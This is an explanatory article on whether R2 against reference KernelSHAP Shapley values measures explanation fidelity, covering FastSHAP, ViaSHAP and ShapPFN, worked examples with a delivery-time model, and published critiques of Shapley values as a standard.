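# R2 against reference Shapley values as a measure of explanation fidelity

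## Shapley values, KernelSHAP and the R2 score

R2 against reference Shapley values is a score for methods that explain the predictions of machine-learning models. These methods give each input feature an attribution, a number for its share in one prediction. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, are one well-known set of attributions, but they take a long time to compute. Researchers who build a faster method therefore compute reference Shapley values for a sample of inputs, usually with an algorithm called KernelSHAP, and use R2, the coefficient of determination, to measure how closely the faster method's attributions match them.

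*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presents ShapPFN, a neural network that makes predictions on tabular data and outputs attributions along with them. Its attributions reached an average R2 of 0.963 against KernelSHAP over 14 datasets, and Sena and Azevedo call the explanations "high-fidelity". Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the explained model does. R2 measures only how closely the attributions match one set of reference values, and researchers disagree about whether a close match amounts to fidelity.

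### A small model and its background set

Take a model that predicts how many minutes a delivery will take, from the distance in kilometres and a traffic level:

minutes = 10 + 2 × distance + distance × traffic

For an address 4 km away at traffic level 3, the prediction is 10 + 8 + 12 = 30 minutes. An attribution method has to divide those minutes between distance and traffic. The last term depends on both features, so the formula alone does not determine the split. The method also needs a reference point, because 30 minutes is long or short only relative to other deliveries.

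Shapley values deal with both problems by switching features off. A coalition is a subset of the features that count as present while the rest count as absent. Two features make four coalitions, including the empty one and the full one. The value function v gives the model's output for each coalition, so it has to define what absence means. Most models cannot run with missing features, so absent features are usually filled in with values from a background set, a collection of data rows, and the outputs are averaged.

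According to the documentation of SHAP, an open-source library that implements these methods, the background set can be the whole training set for small problems, but for larger ones it should be a single reference row or a summary of the data made by clustering. Sena and Azevedo used 150 rows. Two rows are enough here: a delivery with distance 1 and traffic 0, and another with distance 3 and traffic 2.

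| Features present | Inputs to the model (distance, traffic) | Outputs | Value v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) and (3, 2) | 12 and 22 | 17 |
| distance | (4, 0) and (4, 2) | 18 and 26 | 22 |
| traffic | (1, 3) and (3, 3) | 15 and 25 | 20 |
| both | (4, 3) | 30 | 30 |

The value of the empty coalition, 17 minutes, is the base value, which is the model's average output over the background set. The attributions must sum to the remaining 13 minutes.

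Those 13 minutes depend on the background set as well as the model. With a single background row of distance 4 and traffic 0, the base value would be 18 and distance would have the same value whether present or absent, so traffic would get all 12 remaining minutes. Other rules for handling absent features can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

### The Shapley formula

Adding distance to the empty coalition raises the value from 17 to 22 minutes, a gain of 5. Adding it after traffic raises the value from 20 to 30, a gain of 10. The Shapley value of distance is the average over the two orders, 7.5 minutes. Traffic adds 3 minutes when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5.5. The two Shapley values add up to 13 minutes.

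With more features there are more orders, but the rule is the same. For a set N of d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature i to coalition S. The fraction in front is the share of all d! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, both fractions are one half.

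Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. He derived it from conditions that a division should meet, and in the terms of model explanation there are four:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to the value of the full coalition minus the base value.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal attributions.
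- Null player: a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The delivery model illustrates additivity and the null player property. In the part 10 + 2 × distance, traffic is a null player and gets 0. Distance gets 4, which is twice the gap between 4 km and the background average of 2 km. The part distance × traffic gives 3.5 to distance and 5.5 to traffic. Adding the two parts gives 7.5 for distance and 5.5 for traffic, as before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates symmetry with the product term alone, using a value of 1 for both features and a single background row of zeros. Neither feature adds anything without the other, so each gets one half.

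No other rule meets all four conditions. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry, *Shapley value*, lists only three because its efficiency condition also covers the null player. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which the delivery model can illustrate. Any value function, once the base value is subtracted, is a sum of bonuses, each added only when every feature in some group is present. Here the bonuses are 5 minutes for distance, 3 for traffic, and a further 5 for the pair, because 13 − 5 − 3 = 5. The conditions allow only one way to divide each bonus, because the null player condition gives nothing to features outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency together require its members to share equally. Additivity then requires adding up each feature's shares, which gives 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 minutes for distance and 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 for traffic.

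However, the argument takes the value function v as given. It singles out one way to divide v but does not show whether v is a sensible description of the model.

### KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) linked Shapley values to a wide class of explanation methods, those that explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per present feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties within this class: the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The class includes LIME, which fits a weighted linear regression around a single prediction, with weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived the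 weights that make this regression return Shapley values, and the resulting method is KernelSHAP.

The procedure starts by writing each coalition as a row of zeros and ones, with one column per feature, and computing its value v from the background set. It then looks for the attributions whose sums come closest to those values. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the problem with the sum condition spelled out. In the notation used here it is

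$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

with the kernel weights

$$w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the fit must be exact for both. This gives the constraint that the constant equals the base value and the attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value.

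All other coalitions have finite weights, which are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has weight 1/10 and a coalition of five has weight 1/700. Part of this difference offsets the number of coalitions of each size, since there are 10 with one feature and 252 with five. But the five-feature coalitions still have a total weight of only 0.36, compared with 1 for the one-feature coalitions.

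In the delivery model, only two coalitions are neither empty nor full, and both have weight 1/2. Distance alone adds 5 minutes to the base value, and traffic alone adds 3. An unconstrained fit would return exactly 5 and 3, but these sum to 8 and the constraint requires a sum of 13. Splitting the missing 5 minutes equally between the features minimizes the squared error and gives 7.5 for distance and 5.5 for traffic, which are the Shapley values computed earlier.

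Lundberg and Lee proved that the agreement holds for any number of features, provided the regression includes every coalition. Their intuition is that the Shapley formula is a difference between the mean value with the feature and the mean value without it, and that a mean is the solution of a least-squares problem. With suitable weights, least squares on the coalitions reproduces that difference.

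KernelSHAP usually samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights and fits the regression to those alone, so its result is an estimate. As an artificial example, suppose that four draws from the delivery model produce distance alone three times and traffic alone once. Distance alone then counts three times in the fit, which returns 6.25 for distance and 6.75 for traffic, so traffic now ranks above distance. The total is still 13 because the constraint holds for any sample, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual values are correct. Covert and Lee proved that the estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of sampled coalitions grows, but convergence alone doesn't determine how close they are after a given number of draws.

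### Why exact values are expensive, and what amortized explainers do about it

Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, because every existing coalition can be formed with or without it. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, 20 give 1,048,576 and 30 give more than a billion. The model must run once per background row for each coalition, so an exact explanation of one prediction with 20 features and 150 background rows takes about 157 million model runs.

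Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features. By default, the R package *kernelshap* returns exact values only for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more. SHAP samples 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature by default. With 20 features, that is 2,088 coalitions, or 0.2% of the total.

Sampling reduces the computation needed to explain one prediction, but each new prediction needs its own regression and model runs. Sena and Azevedo explained 50 inputs per dataset, using only datasets with few features. In their tests, KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average and 4,016 seconds on the slowest dataset. This is too slow to show an explanation on screen alongside the prediction.

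An amortized explainer moves the work into training. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network that takes an input and outputs all its attributions in one run. Computing many exact Shapley values as training targets would require the slow computation the method is meant to avoid, so it uses the KernelSHAP objective as the training loss. Each training step draws an input and a coalition, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the coalition's value and the sum of the base value and the network's attributions for the features present. After many steps, the network has in effect solved the regressions for all inputs together, and what it learns from one input improves its attributions for similar ones.

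The network's raw attributions may not sum to the right total. Jethani and colleagues correct this by spreading the difference evenly over the features, as when 5 and 3 became 7.5 and 5.5 above, and they prove that this brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values. On three datasets (news articles, census records and company bankruptcies), KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the trained network's accuracy after one pass.

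Later designs merge the explainer with the model it explains. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) describes ViaSHAP, a network that first computes the attributions and then adds them up to get its prediction. ShapPFN applies the idea to a network pre-trained on 256,000 synthetic datasets, so it can handle a new table without being trained on it. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP.

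A user who distrusts a KernelSHAP estimate can sample more coalitions until it settles. A trained explainer is faster, but its estimate for a given input is fixed, and its error depends on how well training went. Its developers have to measure that error against reference values, which are exact or estimated Shapley values for a set of test inputs. Jethani and colleagues and Alkhatib and colleagues both obtained their reference values by running a version of KernelSHAP until it converged.

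### R2, cosine similarity and Spearman correlation

Write φ for the reference values, φ̂ for the explainer's attributions and φ̄ for the mean of the reference values. Then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_j(\phi_j-\hat{\phi}_j)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_j-\bar{\phi})^2}$$

The numerator is the explainer's squared error. The denominator is the squared spread of the reference values around their mean.

Suppose a second delivery is 1 km away at traffic level 1. The model predicts 13 minutes, 4 below the base value, and the same calculation as before gives Shapley values of −3.5 for distance and −0.5 for traffic. The four reference values across both deliveries are 7.5, 5.5, −3.5 and −0.5. If a fast explainer returns 7, 6, −3 and −1, each value is off by half a minute, so the squared errors sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The reference values have a mean of 2.25, and their squared deviations from it sum to 78.75. R2 is 1 − 1/78.75,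 or about 0.987.

An R2 of 1 means that every attribution equals its reference value. An R2 of 0 means that the explainer does no better than guessing the mean reference value, here 2.25, for every feature of every delivery. A negative R2 means that it does worse, and there is no lower limit. The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a widely used Python implementation, has an example with true values of 1, 2 and 3. Estimates of 1, 2, 3 score 1, estimates of 2, 2, 2 score 0, and estimates of 3, 2, 1 score −3. According to the same page, the function is not symmetric. Swapping the explainer's values with the reference values changes the denominator, and generally the score.

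R2 also depends on which values go into one calculation, because its denominator is the squared spread of the reference values. The first delivery alone has reference values of 7.5 and 5.5, so the squared spread is 2. The squared error is 0.5, which gives an R2 of 0.75. The second delivery alone scores 0.89. The same four attributions therefore have an R2 of 0.987 when pooled and 0.82 when averaged over inputs. Alkhatib and colleagues average over inputs. Scikit-learn's user guide *Metrics and scoring* gives a related warning that R2 "may not be meaningfully comparable across different datasets", since the spread differs between them.

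If the reference values are all equal, their spread is zero and R2 is undefined. This happens in Sarpong and Commey's product example, where both features have a reference value of one half. In this case, scikit-learn returns 1 by default for a perfect match and 0 for anything else, even an error in the eighth decimal place.

Papers often report cosine similarity and Spearman rank correlation alongside R2. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors of attributions, so it compares their proportions and ignores their overall scale. Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the attributions and ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same ranking.

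R2, cosine similarity and Spearman correlation can disagree. An explainer that returned exactly double every reference value in the delivery example would have a cosine similarity and a Spearman correlation of 1, but an R2 of −0.26. The measures also disagree in real tests. Sena and Azevedo tried ShapPFN without the part of its training loss that enforces Shapley values, and on a blood-donation dataset that version had an R2 of −0.826 with a cosine similarity of 0.698. On another dataset its R2 was −0.462, although the Spearman correlation was 0.833. Such attributions might still be useful to someone who only wants to know which feature matters most, but they would badly mislead someone who reads them as minutes or probabilities.

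"R2 fidelity" can also refer to a score computed on model outputs, for instance between the predictions of a simple stand-in model and those of the explained model. Such a score is a different quantity from an R2 between two sets of attributions.

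## The case for agreement with reference Shapley values

One reason to score explainers against reference Shapley values is that these values are unique once a researcher has chosen the model, the input and the value function. For the first delivery in the example above, with its two background rows, they are 7.5 minutes for distance and 5.5 for traffic. An explainer that returns 9 and 4 gets the total right but is off by 1.5 minutes on each feature, and anyone can check this by redoing the calculation. Few other kinds of explanation can be checked this way. If a method highlights the ears in a photo of a cat, there is usually no list of correct pixel scores to compare it with.

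The argument applies only to explainers meant to compute Shapley values, although researchers use the comparison more widely. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) publishes a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, which lists SHAP as a common reference for attribution methods in general because of its theoretical grounding. The catalogue also notes the criticism that two explanation methods may share the same biases, so agreement between them is limited evidence that either is correct. A mismatch with SHAP is an error if the explainer is meant to compute Shapley values quickly, but for a method with a different aim, such as LIME with its rule-of-thumb weights, it may only mean that the two methods measure different things.

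### Computation errors and the choice of value function

Reference values also let researchers separate the choice of value function from the accuracy of the algorithm that estimates its Shapley values. Suppose a dispatcher objects to the split of 7.5 and 5.5 because the background set should contain only deliveries from the same city. This objection concerns the value function, so a better algorithm would not resolve it. Even if researchers accept the objection, a split of 9 and 4 is still wrong for the original background set.

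The comparison works only if the reference uses the same value function as the explainer. For example, an explainer that returns 0 for distance and 12 for traffic is exactly right when the background is the single row with distance 4 and traffic 0, but badly wrong for the two-row background set.

Jethani and colleagues tested the two problems separately for FastSHAP. They noted that researchers still disagree about how to remove features from a model, and they designed their method to work with any value function. On a bank-marketing dataset with 17 features, they tried three:

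- Baseline: replace each absent feature with a fixed typical value, either its mean or its most common category.
- Marginal: average the model's output over values of the absent features, drawn without regard to the features that are present.
- Surrogate: train a second model on partly masked inputs to predict what the original model would output, on average, given the features present.

With each value function, the sampling methods needed at least 200 model evaluations, and in some cases nearly 1,000, to match the accuracy of one pass through the trained network. This shows that the network could learn to compute whichever value function its developers chose, but it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

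### FastSHAP and the converged reference

FastSHAP's training loss is the KernelSHAP regression error, averaged over inputs. Jethani and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values, as long as its attributions have the correct sum. For any single input, minimizing the loss is the KernelSHAP problem, and the Shapley values are its only solution, so a network that could produce any output for each input would minimize the loss by returning them.

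A real network has limited capacity and training data, and its training usually stops short of the minimum. The proof doesn't determine how far the network's outputs are from the Shapley values, so Jethani and colleagues measured the distance on four datasets with 12 to 96 features. Computing exact Shapley values for 96 features is infeasible, so they used converged KernelSHAP estimates as the ground truth.

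The comparison between FastSHAP and several sampling methods used the average Euclidean distance between the explainer's attributions and the reference. The original KernelSHAP needed the most evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. A version that samples each coalition together with its complement needed 250 to 1,000 evaluations on three of the datasets. The best competitor, which averages marginal contributions over paired orderings of the features, needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP's advantage therefore depends a good deal on the competitor, but it was large against all of them.

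The reference values also helped with design decisions. On the census data, the average distance from them was 0.050 without the step that corrects the sum of the attributions, and 0.023 with that step in both training and use. A distance of 0.023 is hard to interpret without a scale, though, because it is a small error if typical Shapley values are around 0.3 and a large one if they are around 0.03. R2 has a built-in scale, which is a practical reason to prefer it to a raw distance.

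Jethani and colleagues considered reference values computationally infeasible for images, so they tested FastSHAP by removing or keeping parts of each image and measuring the classifier's accuracy.

### Stochastic amortization

In *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), Covert, Kim and colleagues tried a simpler training objective. They ran a low-compute, inaccurate Shapley estimator once for each training input, then trained a network to predict these noisy estimates using ordinary squared error.

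A network can learn accurate values from inaccurate ones by averaging out their errors, as the delivery model shows. The four uneven KernelSHAP draws described earlier gave 6.25 for distance and 6.75 for traffic. If they had contained distance alone once and traffic alone three times, the estimates would have been 8.75 and 4.25. A network trained on both sets of estimates as targets for the same delivery gets the lowest squared error by predicting their average, which is 7.5 for distance and 5.5 for traffic. In the experiments, each input had only one noisy target, so the network had to average out the noise across similar inputs.

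Covert and colleagues proved more generally that if the estimates are correct on average, the loss on noisy targets equals the loss on exact targets plus a constant, the variance of the noise. The noise then slows training but does not change what the network learns. If the estimates are biased, the network learns the bias too.

The method was tested on a classifier for photos divided into 196 patches. Each patch counts as one feature, so there are about 10<sup>59</sup> possible coalitions. The training targets used between 512 and 3,072 sampled coalitions per photo. The reference values used a million, which took so much computation that they were calculated for only 100 photos. The reported results were squared error, two correlation measures and the share of attributions with the correct sign.

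The trained network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although its training targets were computed from far fewer. With the same amount of computation, it also had a lower error than KernelSHAP run separately on each photo, for datasets of 250 to 10,000 photos, and was about as accurate as FastSHAP.

One of their failures is also good evidence for using a converged reference. Of the three estimators they tried, SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error, but it is biased, and the network they trained on its output did poorly. A network can fit biased targets closely, so a low training loss would not have exposed the problem.

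Covert and colleagues did not report R2 by name. But in a separate experiment on data valuation, which scores training examples instead of features, they divided the squared error by the variance of the reference scores, which gives 1 − R2. They limited their focus to efficient and accurate estimation, noting that other researchers had compared Shapley attributions with other kinds of explanation.

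### ViaSHAP

FastSHAP explains an existing model, whereas ViaSHAP makes its predictions by adding up its own attributions. Alkhatib and colleagues trained ViaSHAP with a loss that combines the usual penalty for wrong predictions with the KernelSHAP regression error, which is multiplied by 10 by default. To get the value of a coalition, they replaced the absent features with a fixed baseline and ran the same network on the result.

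They computed converged KernelSHAP references for every test input in 25 datasets, which had between 5 and 220 features. Their default networks pass the sum of the attributions through a link function to get a probability. This can put the attributions on a different scale from the reference, so for these networks they reported only cosine similarity and Spearman correlation. For networks without a link function, they also reported R2.

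Those R2 scores ranged from 0.333 to 0.9996, with a median of 0.929, and 15 of the 25 datasets scored at least 0.9. The best score came from a dataset with 5 features and the worst from the one with 220. The four lowest scores all came from datasets with more than two classes and at least 27 features. Because the scores vary so much, their average would be little help in predicting the score on a new dataset.

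Alkhatib and colleagues also trained FastSHAP to explain the same ViaSHAP networks. Both explainers had the same model and the same target, so the comparison tested only how accurately each computed that target. ViaSHAP had the higher R2 on 21 of the 25 datasets. Some gaps were large. On a satellite-image dataset, for example, ViaSHAP scored 0.873 and FastSHAP 0.126.

KernelSHAP's early estimates differed markedly from ViaSHAP's attributions, but the two became more similar as KernelSHAP drew more samples and its estimates improved. If ViaSHAP's attributions had been far from the Shapley values, the better estimates should have remained far from ViaSHAP's attributions.

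### ShapPFN

With ShapPFN, Sena and Azevedo applied the ViaSHAP idea to a model that handles many different tables. ShapPFN builds on nanoTabPFN, a small network that receives labeled training rows together with the rows it has to classify. The network turns every cell into a vector, and its layers then alternate between combining information across the features of a row and across the rows of the table.

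Sena and Azevedo replaced the last stage of nanoTabPFN with two components. One uses the training labels to compute a base value that is the same for all test rows. The other computes a contribution for each feature and class in a test row. For each class, the network adds the base value and the features' contributions to get a score, which it then converts to a probability.

To train the contributions, they used a masking procedure:

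1. Run the network on the complete input to get the base value and the contributions.
2. Draw several coalitions of features.
3. For each coalition, fill in the absent features from randomly chosen rows, run the network on each filled-in version and average the outputs.
4. Compare this average with the base value plus the contributions of the features present.
5. Weight the squared differences with the KernelSHAP kernel and add them to the prediction loss.

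In tuning, four coalitions per training step were enough, and using eight rows for filling in gave slightly better results than using two or four. The synthetic training tables had only two to five features. Pre-training took about 3,000 seconds, compared with 250 for nanoTabPFN, but it only has to be done once.

Sena and Azevedo chose KernelSHAP as a well-established reference that works with any model. They used 50 inputs and 150 background rows per dataset, and limited the evaluation to 14 datasets with at most 11 columns because KernelSHAP was too slow on larger ones. They also trained a version with the same architecture but no Shapley loss. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, except for ROC-AUC, which covers a larger collection. ROC-AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

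| Version of ShapPFN | R2 | Cosine similarity | Spearman correlation | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Shapley loss | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.954 | 0.848 |
| Without Shapley loss | 0.179 | 0.750 | 0.687 | 0.837 |

With the Shapley loss, R2 was high on every dataset as well as on average, and the lowest value was 0.919. Without it, the highest was 0.679, and three datasets had negative values. Tuning doesn't seem to explain the result. Eight of the 14 datasets were also used for tuning, and their average R2 was 0.957, compared with 0.970 for the other six.

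KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average and ShapPFN took 0.06, but a few very slow datasets dominate KernelSHAP's average. On individual datasets, ShapPFN was about 88 to 50,000 times faster, with a geometric mean of 1,364. ShapPFN also predicted as well as nanoTabPFN (both had a ROC-AUC of 0.848), so producing explanations did not visibly reduce accuracy.

Without the Shapley loss, the network's attributions still add up exactly to its output, because the architecture guarantees it. But the prediction loss depends only on the total. In the delivery example, contributions of 13 and 0, 0 and 13, or 100 and −87 would all give the same prediction of 30 minutes, so training for predictions alone does not favor 7.5 and 5.5. The experiment therefore suggests that the Shapley loss, not the additive design, produces the agreement. It also shows that R2 can distinguish between two sets of attributions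 that both pass a check on their sum.

The two versions are different networks, so each needs its own reference values. Sena and Azevedo list a single KernelSHAP time per dataset and do not say whether they ran it on both versions. If they used the same reference values for both, part of the gap would come from differences between the networks.

Their conclusion also goes further than those of the earlier papers. They write that the Shapley loss is "essential for faithful explanations", but the scores support only the narrower claim that it is essential for attributions close to KernelSHAP's. The claim about faithfulness also depends on the assumption that Shapley values with this value function describe the model well.

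### Training and scoring with the same regression

FastSHAP, ViaSHAP and ShapPFN all train on the regression that defines KernelSHAP, and KernelSHAP also supplies the reference values. A critic could say that this builds in some of the agreement, so that a high R2 mostly shows that training succeeded. The connection is even closer for ShapPFN, because Sena and Azevedo considered only settings that gave a cosine similarity above 0.95 with KernelSHAP, then chose the one with the best predictions.

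Defenders can accept this description, because finding out whether training succeeded is what the score is for. The training loss cannot settle that question. Suppose an explainer assigns *a* minutes to distance and 13 − *a* to traffic in the delivery example. Its average squared error over the two one-feature coalitions is

$$\tfrac12(5-a)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(3-(13-a)\bigr)^2=(a-7.5)^2+6.25$$

Even the exact Shapley values have a loss of 6.25, because the model adds a bonus of 5 minutes only when both features are present, and no pair of fixed contributions can reproduce that. A loss of 7.25 means each attribution is off by one minute. But a developer who sees only the 7.25 cannot tell how much of it is error and how much comes from the interaction between the features.

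The loss is even less informative when there are more features. Covert and colleagues derived limits on how far an explainer can be from the Shapley values when its loss is a given amount above the minimum. These limits loosen as the number of features grows, so a nearly minimal loss may still allow large errors.

Training on the right objective also doesn't guarantee agreement. Alkhatib and colleagues trained a version of ViaSHAP that filled in absent features from 128 background rows instead of using a fixed baseline, and compared it with a reference that used the same kind of value function. R2 was negative on 11 of 14 datasets and was −14.28 on one of them. They had no explanation and called for further investigation. ShapPFN also fills in absent features from other rows and scored well, so the value function alone can't be the cause. Too much weight on the Shapley loss can also reduce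 agreement. When Sena and Azevedo raised the weight from 1 to 50, cosine similarity fell from 0.979 to 0.890.

Covert and colleagues offer more direct evidence against circularity. Some of their training targets came from permutation sampling, which averages a feature's marginal contributions over random orders and involves no regression. The networks trained on these targets came much closer to the KernelSHAP reference than the targets did. Two different procedures with the same theoretical answer thus led to similar values, as they should if both work.

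The objection is stronger for ViaSHAP and ShapPFN, where training changes the model as well as its attributions. FastSHAP explains a fixed model, so it cannot reduce the 6.25 in the delivery example, but a ViaSHAP or ShapPFN network can remove it by ignoring the interaction between distance and traffic. Alkhatib and colleagues' proof that the best possible ViaSHAP network outputs exact Shapley values assumes a Shapley loss of zero, which is only possible if the network has no interactions between features.

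The prediction loss counteracts this, since a network that ignores a real interaction will usually predict worse. Neither ViaSHAP nor ShapPFN was less accurate overall than a similar network without the Shapley loss, but neither paper reports how strong the remaining interactions are. Their R2 scores may partly reflect models that are easier to explain, and they are weak evidence of how well the same training would explain an existing model.

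All these explainers also use the same value function as their reference. If its way of filling in absent features misrepresents the model, the explainer and the reference will be wrong in the same way, and R2 will stay high. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that accurate Shapley values may still fail to capture causal or domain-relevant reasoning, and may mislead users.

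## The case that Shapley values are the wrong standard

An explainer that returned exact Shapley values for every input would have an R2 of 1, but its attributions could still mislead people about how the model behaves. Several research groups have argued this since 2020, using worked examples and proofs. They object to the Shapley values themselves, so a more accurate reference or a better-trained explainer would not resolve their objections.

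### Same attributions, different behavior

When the value function replaces absent features with 0, the model f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 0 unless both features are present. For the input (2, 3), the full coalition has a value of 6 and the other three coalitions have a value of 0. Each feature adds 0 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so both Shapley values are 3. The input (1, 6) has the same four coalition values, so it has the same attributions.

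| Input | Attributions | Output | Output after raising x₁ by 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| (1, 6) | 3 and 3 | 6 | 12 | +6 |

The attributions are exact in both cases, but nobody could tell from them alone that the output is twice as sensitive to x₁ in the second.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature has a Shapley value of f(x)/d, even when one feature is far larger than the rest. In a linear model with independent features, by contrast, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from its average, so a user who knows that difference can recover the coefficient.

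Kumar and colleagues connect this difference to Shapley's additivity condition. Without it, other rules become possible, such as an equal split among features that are not null players. That rule would be useless for a linear model because it ignores the coefficients. But for a product of zero-centered features, Shapley values are exactly this equal split.

The sign of an attribution can also mislead. In another of their examples, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and its only feature follows a standard normal distribution, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the feature's Shapley value is also 2. That score is the maximum, so a higher x would lower it (to 1 at x = 2), even though the positive Shapley value might suggest the opposite.

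Attributions can also depend on how many columns hold the same information. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and average zero, and a third column is an exact copy of x₂. If the value function averages over inputs that are plausible given the features present, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give 4 for x₁ and 1 each for x₂ and its copy when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Without the copy, x₁ and x₂ get 3 each. The predictions are the same either way, so two audits of effectively the same model could disagree about how much a sensitive feature matters.

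These examples show that some common readings of Shapley values can mislead, but they don't show how often trained models produce such cases. Kumar and colleagues still accept Shapley values in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

### An impossibility theorem for local questions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized the problem to a whole class of methods. They asked whether attributions can show how a prediction changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. This information would help a loan applicant decide whether to raise or lower a feature to get approved, or help a hospital check whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

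The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: another name for the efficiency condition, that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

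The proof requires the background set to include values outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about, which it almost always does. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behavior inside the neighborhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models aren't.

A delivery model that uses only distance shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the model predicts 30 minutes for an address 4 km away, and the only background row is an address 1 km away with a prediction of 20 minutes. Distance is the only feature, so it gets the whole difference of 10 minutes. Every model with these two predictions gives the same attribution, whether its predicted time rises beyond 4 km or falls because longer trips go by motorbike. Conversely, if the prediction at 1 km were 40 minutes, the attribution would be −10, even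 though the model's predictions near 4 km had not changed.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this freedom exists in general. For any local behavior and any attribution value, a rich enough class contains a model that has both. Now suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the output is rising or falling. Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer for a rising model and sensitivity the probability of a correct answer for a falling one, each for the least favorable model of its kind. The theorem is then

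$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip gets one half on each, so it already reaches the limit.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be informative about some models, and a user who knows more about how the model was trained might do better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

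They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

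The tabular SHAP values were KernelSHAP estimates from 100 background samples and 500 sampled coalitions, so some of the failures may be due to estimation error. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to exact values.

The result matters because people do conclude from a Shapley value close to zero that a feature has no effect, which such a value does not establish. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

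The theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties, but many methods are both complete and linear. Other methods can succeed where these fail. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient always distinguishes a sensitive output from an insensitive one. In the product example, the gradient with respect to x₁ is 3 at (2, 3) and 6 at (1, 6), which are the correct changes in output per unit increase in x₁.

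*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, roughly, that equally good models can rank the same features differently. This is a reason to distrust a ranking from one of many possible models, but it does not show that the ranking misdescribes that model, which is what a fidelity score is meant to detect.

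### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Researchers in logic-based explanation have a different objection, based on which features guarantee a prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

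Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva first showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that exact Shapley values can conflict with this definition. An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero value, a relevant one can get zero, and an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

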